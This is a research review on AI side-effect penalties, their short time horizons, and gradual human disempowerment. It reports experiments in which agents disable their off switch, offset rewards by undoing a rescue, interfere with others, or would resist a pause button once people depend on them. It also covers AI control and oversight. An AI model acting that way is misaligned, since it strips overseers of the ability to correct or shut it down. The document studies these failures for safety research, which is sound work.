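# Side-effect penalties with short horizons and the slow loss of human influence

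## Side-effect penalties, time horizons and gradual disempowerment

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. Researchers devised these penalties to prevent quick, local damage, such as a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room or a virus-removal program deleting files unnecessarily. Gradual disempowerment is the claim that humanity could slowly lose its influence over society through many small changes, without any single takeover by machines. A penalty usually covers one step, a short simulated future or one run of the agent. A gradual loss of influence would take years and could happen without any single change looking alarming. Whether a penalty could detect such a loss is partly a technical question, which researchers discuss in terms taken from reinforcement learning, the branch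 of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

### Agents, episodes and horizons

An agent is a system that takes actions in an environment and receives observations in return. In the usual set-up, which Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses actions using a rule called a policy and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. If the task has an end, one run from start to end is an *episode*, after which the agent begins again from a new starting state. Murphy's example is a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both the user and the bot. If the interaction could go on forever, the task is *continual*, and the designer uses the average reward instead of the total.

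Most methods count later rewards for less. The designer picks a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, and shrinks the weight of each later step by that factor. The total is the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T expects to last about T steps. This gives the common rule that the *effective horizon*, the distance ahead that still matters to the agent, is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Its length in clock time depends on the length of a step. At a tenth of a second per step, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds.

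*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives an exact definition. Choose a tolerance η. The effective horizon is then the smallest number of steps H for which everything later carries at most a share η of the total weight:

$$H(\eta) = \min\Big\{H : (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=H}^{\infty}\gamma^k \le \eta\Big\}$$

The left-hand side of the inequality simplifies to γ to the power H. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1%, H is 459 steps. The rule of thumb gives 100 steps, which is looser because about 37% of the weight still lies beyond that point. By either measure, an event several thousand steps away has almost no effect on what the agent learns.

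### World models

Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the present state and a candidate action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls it an internal simulator. The agent can feed each prediction back in with another action to simulate a longer sequence. Oh calls an imagined sequence a *rollout* and uses *trajectory* only for a sequence of steps that took place in the environment. Many world models compress an image or other input into a compact state, predict how that state evolves, and convert the result back into an observation when someone needs to look at it.

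Rollouts let an agent compare actions without trying them, which is useful when a trial would be slow, expensive or dangerous. They also let it estimate what would have happened under another action, including no action. But a learned model usually makes a small error in predicting the next state, called its *one-step error*. Because each prediction starts from the previous one, the error can grow along the rollout, which researchers call *compounding error*. Here, *horizon* means how far ahead a prediction or a penalty extends, in steps or in clock time.

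### The form of a side-effect penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, motivate the penalty with two cases. In one, an agent must get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent must make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both involve irreversible damage, and a flat ban on irreversible actions would make the omelette impossible. So Krakovna and colleagues put a price on the damage. At every step the agent receives

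$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and d measures how far the new state deviates from a *baseline* state s′. The weight β sets how heavily deviation is penalized. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that breaking a vase and breaking a few eggs each incur a penalty of 1. Walking round the vase loses only 0.1 of reward in wasted time, so the agent walks round it. Making an omelette earns a reward of 10, so the agent breaks the eggs.

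The formula does not specify the baseline or the deviation measure. The baseline is often the world as it would be had the agent done nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues assume a special "no-op" action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that such a baseline is a reference for measuring impact, not how well the agent performs. The agent can be assumed to do nothing for the whole episode, or to do nothing only at the latest step, with its earlier actions left in place. The latter is called the *stepwise inaction baseline*. In experiments in simulated worlds, this choice has had large effects on what agents learn. The deviation measure might be, for instance, the number of states the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

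A penalty that checks only the next step can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step and breaks only later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two *inaction rollouts*, simulated futures in which the agent does nothing from a given point on. One starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline, and the vase breaks only in the first. They weight the steps of these rollouts by powers of γ, so the discount factor sets how far ahead the penalty counts effects as well as how far ahead the agent plans. The comparison also requires a way to simulate these futures. In a small simulated world that can be the simulator itself, but elsewhere it would have to be a learned world model.

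Researchers have since applied the idea to agents built on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm a team outside the exchange. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and lowered the success rate of the agents asking for help by the same margin. The penalty therefore worked partly by making agents less cooperative. The harms in this experiment were easy to measure, though, because they were downstream errors that an automatic check could report within the same run.

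### The claim of gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that no such check would detect. In its account, large societal systems currently give people roughly what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment, a word AI researchers more often apply to single AI systems. People maintain it partly through explicit control, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because economies, cultures and states cannot run without human labour and thought. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

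The economy is the clearest example. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and their influence as customers shrinks with their wages. Workers also lose explicit control, since a strike has little force when the employer can do without the strikers, and a harmful industry that once struggled to recruit can staff itself with AI.

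States depend on their citizens for taxes, administration and military service. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on oil revenue or similar income. These states need less cooperation from their citizens, so they can act more independently of them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI profits would be in a similar position. If its police or army were automated, they would have no officers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but votes would decide less if politicians relied on AI to draft legislation and explain existing law.

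The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas, customs and stories have always depended on people to pass them on, so a practice that ruined the communities that followed it tended to disappear with them. AI systems already write, recommend and converse. As they take over more of the work of creating and selecting culture, that limit on harmful practices weakens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another often just moves the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects household spending, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use the proceeds to influence policy and public opinion, which speeds up automation.

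Much of this could feel pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic and political decisions falls, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Their co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that there might be a long period in which things are "kind of OK". He explained the underlying mechanism by saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

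The argument is awkward for anyone designing penalties because it doesn't require any AI system to misbehave. Societal systems can drift while every AI follows its instructions correctly, and the loss of human influence can come from "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", with no single harmful side effect, such as a broken vase, for a penalty to detect.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical parallels, and do not measure a rate of decline. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. He thinks this leaves out the strikes, movements, political conflicts and changes of mind with which societies have met earlier technologies, and that a society sliding towards catastrophe without real opposition is implausible. This is a serious objection to the scenario's end state.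 It matters less for detection, because people have to notice a loss before they can organise against it. The possibility of resistance does make forecasting harder, since a trend that can branch or reverse is harder to predict than one that continues.

Not every loss of influence amounts to disempowerment. In this report, *human influence* means how much what happens in a system still depends on human choices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a comparable scale, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Dependence on AI alone does not meet that test.

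### A scheduling assistant over five years

Society is too large to reason about step by step, so this example follows a hypothetical organisation that uses an AI assistant to arrange its meetings. The assistant works in one session a day for five years, or 1,825 sessions. In each session it reads the day's requests, proposes times, draws up invitation lists and orders the agendas, and staff accept or change its proposals. The assistant then resets, but the calendar and the staff's habits carry over to the next session.

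Even if every proposal is sensible, a manager who accepts one without checking is slightly more likely to accept the next, and the assistant's defaults gradually decide more about who attends meetings and which project gets discussed while people are still fresh. The share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice is that person's *reliance*, written ε. In this organisation, human influence falls as ε rises, by amounts too small to notice on any given day. Nobody has asked the assistant to gain influence, and the organisation may well run better than before.

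*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the members of these teams have given up much of their own judgement and the teams still win, work that matters to everyone could move away from human values without any AI acting alone.

A side-effect penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline measures the difference between the world after one proposal and the world in which the assistant skipped that proposal. The staff's habits are almost identical in the two, so the deviation is close to zero. A baseline that covers the whole episode hardly helps if the episode is one day long, because each morning's comparison starts from an organisation already changed by all the earlier sessions.

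Carrying the discount across sessions does not solve the problem by itself. If each session is a single step and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 sessions, a little over three months, and a loss in the final session weighs about one hundred-millionth as much as the same loss today. An effective horizon of five years needs γ of about 0.99945. Setting that value is easy, but the penalty would then depend on a rollout of how the organisation develops over five years, with and without a given proposal, and the designer would need a model that can produce one.

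The deviation measure also matters. Two weeks can have identical calendars but differ completely in who chose the entries, and a measure based only on the calendar would score them the same.

Researchers who study conversational AI have found a similar mismatch. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even if a check at launch shows that no single answer can do much harm, later conversations change how much harm an answer can do, because users gradually stop second-guessing the system. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models and long-term well-being, also argues that single-session evaluations miss repeated small nudges that add up to over-reliance or entrenched beliefs. Training over longer horizons is difficult too, because feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and the optimiser follows whatever signal is dense and available,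 such as a user's approval at the end of a turn.

Two questions follow for the scheduling assistant and the larger systems it represents. The first is whether a penalty can register a loss of influence made up of steps this small, and the second is whether a model can predict that loss years ahead. Evidence on the first comes from experiments in simulated worlds, mathematical models of repeated interaction and studies of people who use AI for weeks or months. Evidence on the second comes from error bounds, measured error growth in learned world models and the record of long-range estimates, including those based on a *short-term proxy* (an outcome measured early that stands in for an effect years later).

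## Experiments with side-effect penalties in simulated worlds

Researchers have tested side-effect penalties mostly in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square and an episode often ends within 20 steps. Nobody designed these worlds to study a slow loss of influence, but each has a known right answer. An experimenter can therefore see exactly which effects a penalty catches, how long after the action those effects appear, and how much information about the future the penalty needs.

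### Baselines and the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in worlds that they built to expose bad incentives.

The *starting-state baseline* compares the current state of the world with its state when the agent began. One test world is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt moves a dish one square after every action, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for walking to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can never return to the starting state. An agent penalized for this has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*.

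The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing for the whole episode. The person would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent leaves the dish alone. This baseline fails in another simulated world, where the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can end the penalty by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

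With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But all the agent's earlier actions become part of the baseline. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase later breaks in the baseline as well, because the baseline starts from a world with a vase on the belt. Without inaction rollouts, which count the breakage at the step that caused it, no step would be penalized for the broken vase.

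Krakovna and colleagues then had to choose what to compare. They define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability. A state five steps away has a reachability of 0.95 if γ_r is 0.99, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all the states S of the world, compared with the baseline s′:

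$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The average makes the measure sensitive to the size of the damage. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty after any irreversible act, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

With the stepwise baseline, each reachability in this formula becomes a discounted average along an inaction rollout:

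$$RV_s(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}; s\big)$$

Here the state inside R is the one the world would be in after k steps of inaction. If a set of states becomes unreachable only k steps into the rollout, the penalty for that loss is about γ^k times the penalty for an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks two steps later still incurs 98% of the full penalty, but a loss as distant as the scheduling assistant's final session would add almost nothing. The rollout has no fixed end, but the discount limits its length in practice.

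The agents learned by *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Krakovna and colleagues trained them for 10,000 episodes, tuned the penalty weight β separately for each case, and averaged 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi restaurant with the starting-state baseline. It also scored 0 on the vase, in an episode of 20 steps, with the inaction baseline and discounted reachability. With the stepwise baseline, it did well in every world where they ran it, including one in which the agent must push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. The simpler measure scored 0 on the box with all three baselines.

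This was possible because the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and the program could track reachability between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue each of them. For auxiliary reward R_i, let Q_i(s, a) be the return that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and pursued R_i as well as possible from then on. Let ∅ be the no-op. Then

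$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The division keeps the penalty on a sensible scale whatever the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets its weight.

AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, which lets it keep abilities it would otherwise lose. Penalizing gains could also matter for human influence. An assistant whose proposals the staff accept more readily can achieve more of almost any goal, and AUP would in principle penalize that increase. But the penalty depends on how much one proposal increases the assistant's ability, which is very little. AUP also measures only what the agent can do, so it does not penalize a change that reduces people's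 influence without affecting the agent's own abilities.

Turner and colleagues ran AUP in five gridworlds. Each episode ended when the agent reached its goal, when it was shut down, or after 20 steps. The discount factor was 0.996, for an effective horizon of 250 steps, more than twelve times the longest episode. The main version had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead. To compute the penalty for an action, it simulated two rollouts, one in which it took the action and then did nothing until step 9, and one in which it did nothing throughout. It then compared the auxiliary values at the end of each.

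This version got the best outcome in all five worlds. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. With a starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet it should have left alone. With an inaction baseline, it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. With a penalty on losses only, it disabled its off switch. Rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts covered the relevant interaction, which nine steps can easily do in a world that ends after 20.

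A model-free version, which needed less computation, compared the learned values directly, with no rollout. It passed four worlds and failed the one with the off switch, in which the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. Turner and colleagues explain the failure with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. In their example, the value of disabling the switch immediately is 1/(1 − γ), or 250, and the value of waiting one step is γ/(1 − γ), or 249, so the penalty is 1. The gap is small because the value of waiting assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary reward as well as it can from the next step on, which means disabling the switch then. With a rollout, the gap is close to 250, because an agent that keeps doing nothing is off by the end of the rollout. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when the penalty weight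 λ was above 1. At that weight it also never walked to the goal in the other worlds, because reaching the goal ends the episode, reduces every auxiliary value to zero and leaves a net reward of 1 − λ.

A one-step comparison therefore gives too small a penalty to any action that the agent could equally well take a step later. This is a serious weakness in slow processes, where almost no single step is the last chance to do something.

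Lengthening the horizon by raising γ did not help either. In the world with a crate that the agent must not push into a corner, results were best at about 0.996. At lower γ, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurred large penalties. As γ approached 1, performance fell because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. Each value sums rewards over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and Q-learning passes information back one step at a time. The agents trained for 6,000 episodes, at most 120,000 steps in all. The penalty is also a small difference between two large learned numbers, so errors in either can easily exceed it.

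### Longer episodes in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved AUP from the gridworlds, which had a few dozen states, to SafeLife, whose worlds have billions. SafeLife is a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk around and create or destroy cells.

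The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, and damage to these counted as the side effect. At the end of each episode, the researchers calculated a side-effect score, hidden from the agent, by comparing the green cells with the arrangement that would have existed after the same number of steps without interference.

Random auxiliary rewards over so many states would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers used a single one. Training involved no rollouts or world model. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning to estimate the auxiliary values. The agent then trained on the task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, and for longer on the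 task with the most green cells.

The comparison was with an agent trained on the task reward alone, using a standard algorithm called PPO.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |
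| Remove red cells | About three quarters | About the same |

A cruder penalty on nearly every cell that differed from the start of the episode did better on side effects in two of the three worlds where nothing changed by itself, and about as well in the third, but it earned less reward in all three. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

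These are the best results for any penalty in a complex world, and they came with a short horizon. The discount factor was 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps, while AUP's episodes in the world with more green cells averaged about 780 steps by the end of training. The penalty still reduced damage that the researchers measured hundreds of steps later, probably because the damage began with an immediate change. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a green pattern lowers the value of almost any goal at once. A slow loss of influence doesn't begin with such an immediate change. Turner and colleagues also warn that AUP may miss effects that occur too far from the agent to alter its auxiliary values.

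They also prove why reversible actions cost little. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then for any reward between 0 and 1 the values of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.97 and k = 3, the limit is 2.9, while the largest possible difference is about 33. A designer wants a low limit for a crate that the agent can push back, and it let the AUP agent move around more freely than the agent with the cruder penalty. It also means that a change that is easy to reverse today incurs only a small penalty, even if it belongs to a series that nobody will reverse.

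The agent's behavior was sensitive to the penalty weight, λ. At five times the default value, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Side effects tended to increase as the researchers trained a single agent on more worlds.

### Effects after the task ends

All the penalties so far stop with the episode. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. Their agent earns extra reward for leaving the world in a state from which it could carry out another task. The world does not reset in between, much as the scheduling assistant's calendar and the staff's habits carry over from one session to the next. The extra reward in state s is

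$$\text{Extra}(s) = \beta \cdot D(s) \cdot \sum_i F(i) \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Each future task i is to reach some goal state. F(i) is the task's probability, and N_i is the number of steps it would take. The factor D is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step. With γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away is worth about 0.37.

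Used alone, this reward brings back interference, because the agent can keep future tasks involving sushi possible by stopping people from eating it. The researchers therefore added a baseline, an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. The real agent earns credit only for goals that both agents could reach.

This baseline runs from the start of the episode because the stepwise version fails in one case even with inaction rollouts. An agent has to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase falls in the rollout, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door uses a step and earns nothing.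 With the baseline set at the start of the episode, the default is a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. This is an advantage for slow changes, because the comparison covers everything the agent has done in the episode and rewards it for repairing earlier damage, but it can also bring back offsetting.

The exact version of the method, with the baseline, caused no interference and no side effects in the four gridworlds where the researchers could run it. It ran out of memory in a fifth, which had three boxes to avoid and three coins to collect. A neural-network approximation ran in all five but was less reliable. In the largest world, it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. The exact version used a discount of 0.99 and the approximation 0.95, so their effective horizons were about 100 and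 20 steps. To model the baseline, the agents recorded what happened when they did nothing and assumed that the world would stay still wherever they had not yet tried this. In these worlds, the results were similar to those from an exact model.

The future tasks still belong to the agent. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, count what *others* will be able to do. One agent learns, finishes and leaves, and other agents then use the same environment. When the first agent reaches its final state s′, it receives

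$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here r₁ is the first agent's own reward, each V is a possible function giving another agent's expected future return, and P(V) is the probability of that function. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts. Before the final state, only the first agent's own reward applies. In a variant that penalizes harm without rewarding help, each V(s′) is capped at the value of the first agent's starting state.

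In experiments in a simulated kitchen, an agent's side effects depended on whose future abilities its reward counted. In one test, cooking contaminates the kitchen and the next cook has a peanut allergy. An agent that considers only its own future abilities cleans up in one step, which leaves the allergic cook unable to work. A considerate agent, whose reward counts the next cook's abilities, takes two steps to disinfect. In another test, a tall agent that imagines itself as the next user puts the salt on the top shelf, and a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. The considerate agent can also help without being asked. It takes one step to turn the oven on before leaving, which saves the next cook two steps.

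In a world where agents build boxes from materials, a small α₂ made the first agent return a shared key, which lowered its own reward only slightly and helped the second agent a lot. As α₂ rose, the first agent became too considerate. It began to carry materials for the second agent, and their average reward fell.

This method has a longer horizon than the earlier ones because it counts the others' whole expected return after the agent leaves. It also learns without a world model. But someone has to supply the probabilities of the others' value functions, and the agent may do harm if these are wrong. In some settings the agent can also gain by never finishing. A more important limitation for gradual disempowerment is that the method assumes the other agents follow fixed policies. In the scheduling example, the loss consists of changes in the staff's own behaviour, so the method cannot detect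 it, however long its horizon.

### Rewarding long-term human power

In the introduction to his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner describes a scenario close to gradual disempowerment. Thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's attention and money, each hard to remove, until "Humanity has effectively lost control of the future." He calls the scenario implausibly specific. He tests AUP in gridworlds and SafeLife, neither of which contains anything like this scenario.

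Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, address the problem more directly. They give the agent, which they call a robot, no outside task at all. Its only objective is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, and it makes no guess about which goals they have. For each person h and each possible goal g, the robot estimates the probability V_h that the person would reach the goal, allowing for habits, mistakes and social norms. The person's power is

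$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has zero bits, because the squared probabilities of the four outcomes are one quarter each and add up to 1, whose logarithm is 0. The robot combines people's scores in a way that favours those with the least power. With the recommended settings, if everyone has one bit, it will not take away one person's last choice, however much power that would give one other person.

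Two discount factors set the horizon. The first, γ_h, applies to people's goals, so a low value counts only what people can achieve soon. The second, γ_r, sets how heavily the robot weighs people's power at later times:

$$V_r(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_r^t\, U_r(s_t)$$

where U_r is the combined power score at one moment. This objective differs from the penalties above because it makes the future of human influence the quantity that the agent optimizes.

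Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in one small gridworld, with both factors at 0.99. A locked door stood between a person and the goal, and only the robot could open it. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce sensible help. It provides little evidence about slow losses of influence, because the robot only had to remove one obstacle.

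Their 2026 successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cites Kulveit and colleagues among its motivations and derives the objective from axioms. It contains no experiments, which Heitzig and Potham leave to a companion paper. If P(s) is the combined power of everyone at one moment, long-term power is now

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u \ge t}\gamma_r^{u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

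where η controls how strongly the robot avoids uneven power over time and ρ how strongly it avoids uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham argue that this form discourages disempowerment even in the far future. A delay multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, the logarithm turns the factor into a constant, and the robot's choice depends only on differences between options. The argument works if everything is delayed alike. It does not work for two futures that are identical for years and then diverge, because the sum also contains all the ordinary days in between. With γ_r = 0.99, one step a day and constant power until then, a drop in power after 1,825 days changes L by about as little as the scheduling example suggested, a few hundred-millionths of a bit. For slow losses, γ_r would still have to be very close to 1.

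Dependence on the robot is a harder problem. The robot calculates people's power on the assumption that it will keep helping them, so someone who can reach many goals only with its help counts as powerful. Heitzig and Potham note that discouraging dependence would need an addition, such as making the robot assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or even against human power. In their analysis of a pause button, the robot usually leaves the button working, but disables it when a pause would reduce the person's power too much. The reduction is larger the more the person has come to depend on the robot. Without an addition like this, a population that had slowly handed its affairs to the robot would have given it a reason to resist being paused.

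Both papers take the world model as given, and the 2026 paper treats training the model as out of scope. The model would need to describe how people behave for each goal they might have, and how the robot's past actions affect that behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that flawed training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models that overstate how much the robot's actions empower people.

### Rollouts, chaos and the meaning of doing nothing

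*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) is a collection of objections to this whole family of penalties, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans call impact regularizers. They ran no experiments, but several of their objections become more serious over long horizons.

In AUP and stepwise relative reachability, rollouts assume that the agent takes one action and then does nothing for the rest of the simulated future. When the agent evaluates a jump, the rollout therefore leaves out the actions it would take to land, which can overstate the harm. For the scheduling assistant, the same assumption hides the harm. In its rollout, the assistant makes one proposal and then does nothing for five years, so the staff go back to arranging their own meetings and the simulation omits the continued use that builds up reliance. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating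 the agent's current policy instead of inaction. That would capture the loss of human influence, but if the baseline rollout still assumed inaction, the penalty for each proposal would also include the effects of all the proposals after it.

Chaos is another difficulty. In many real environments a tiny change soon leads to a completely different state, so any action looks like a large deviation from inaction. The agent does nothing if the penalty weight is high, and if the weight is low it acts, but the penalty can no longer distinguish harm from noise. For example, an agent changes the weather by moving around, which usually doesn't matter but might cause a hurricane. A more detailed predictive model makes the problem worse because the agent finds more differences. An organisation is probably chaotic in the same way, because moving one meeting changes who talks to whom for months.

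SafeLife provides some evidence against the strongest version of this worry. The Game of Life is chaotic, yet AUP reduced side effects there without paralysing the agent at the default weight. But it used a one-number summary of the world, a 33-step horizon and no rollouts, so chaos had little time to affect the penalty. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier advised designers to describe the world more coarsely. Lindner and colleagues object that a coarser description leaves the world just as sensitive to small disturbances, and that an advanced system may change its own description. They see more promise in another of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas, which is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two specific futures. As of 2021, they knew of no implementation.

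Doing nothing can also be dangerous, since an agent driving a car on a motorway will crash if it stops acting. In their work on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues note that under the stepwise baseline, an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have wrecked the car. The more an organisation relies on an assistant, the worse the assistant's absence would be, so almost any continued involvement looks harmless against a stepwise baseline.

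Finally, a larger side effect is not always more harmful. If the penalty on a chemical plant counts the mass of its waste, the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Telling harmful changes from harmless ones requires a value judgement, which the designer hoped to avoid writing down.

### Language-model agents

A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that applied relative reachability, AUP or a similar baseline penalty to an agent built on a language model. The nearest case, in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, penalised harmful favours using an automatic check within the run and had no inaction baseline. The search did not cover penalties that use learned world models for their rollouts. The only such model in the experiments above was the future-task agents' record of inaction outcomes.

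Most work on language-model agents has taken other approaches. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the main ones. ToolEmu replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so testers can see risky actions without their consequences. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise a risky sequence of actions, and AgentHarm measures how readily agents complete harmful tasks. Other systems intervene while the agent runs. Progent grants each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks calls that would be hard to reverse. POLAR has a similar aim to relative reachability, but it judges each call separately and would allow a sensible meeting proposal every time.

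Some simulations run longer. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated business for up to 88 days. One test of nine models tracked whether agents kept more standing cover against stock shortfalls in quarters when shortfalls cost them customers. The delayed consequences are the agent's own profits and losses, so the benchmark tests foresight rather than restraint. It shows that researchers can build a simulated world that runs for a business quarter and in which an early decision has a measurable late effect, but nobody appears to have added a side-effect penalty to such a world.

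The table lists how far ahead each method extended in its tests, and the model of the world that it used.

| Method | Horizon | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | Inaction rollouts with no fixed end, weighted by γ; 20-step episodes in the vase world | Perfect, for the outcomes of doing nothing |
| AUP in gridworlds, with rollouts | Rollouts to step 9; values discounted at 0.996 (about 250 steps); episodes of at most 20 steps | Perfect |
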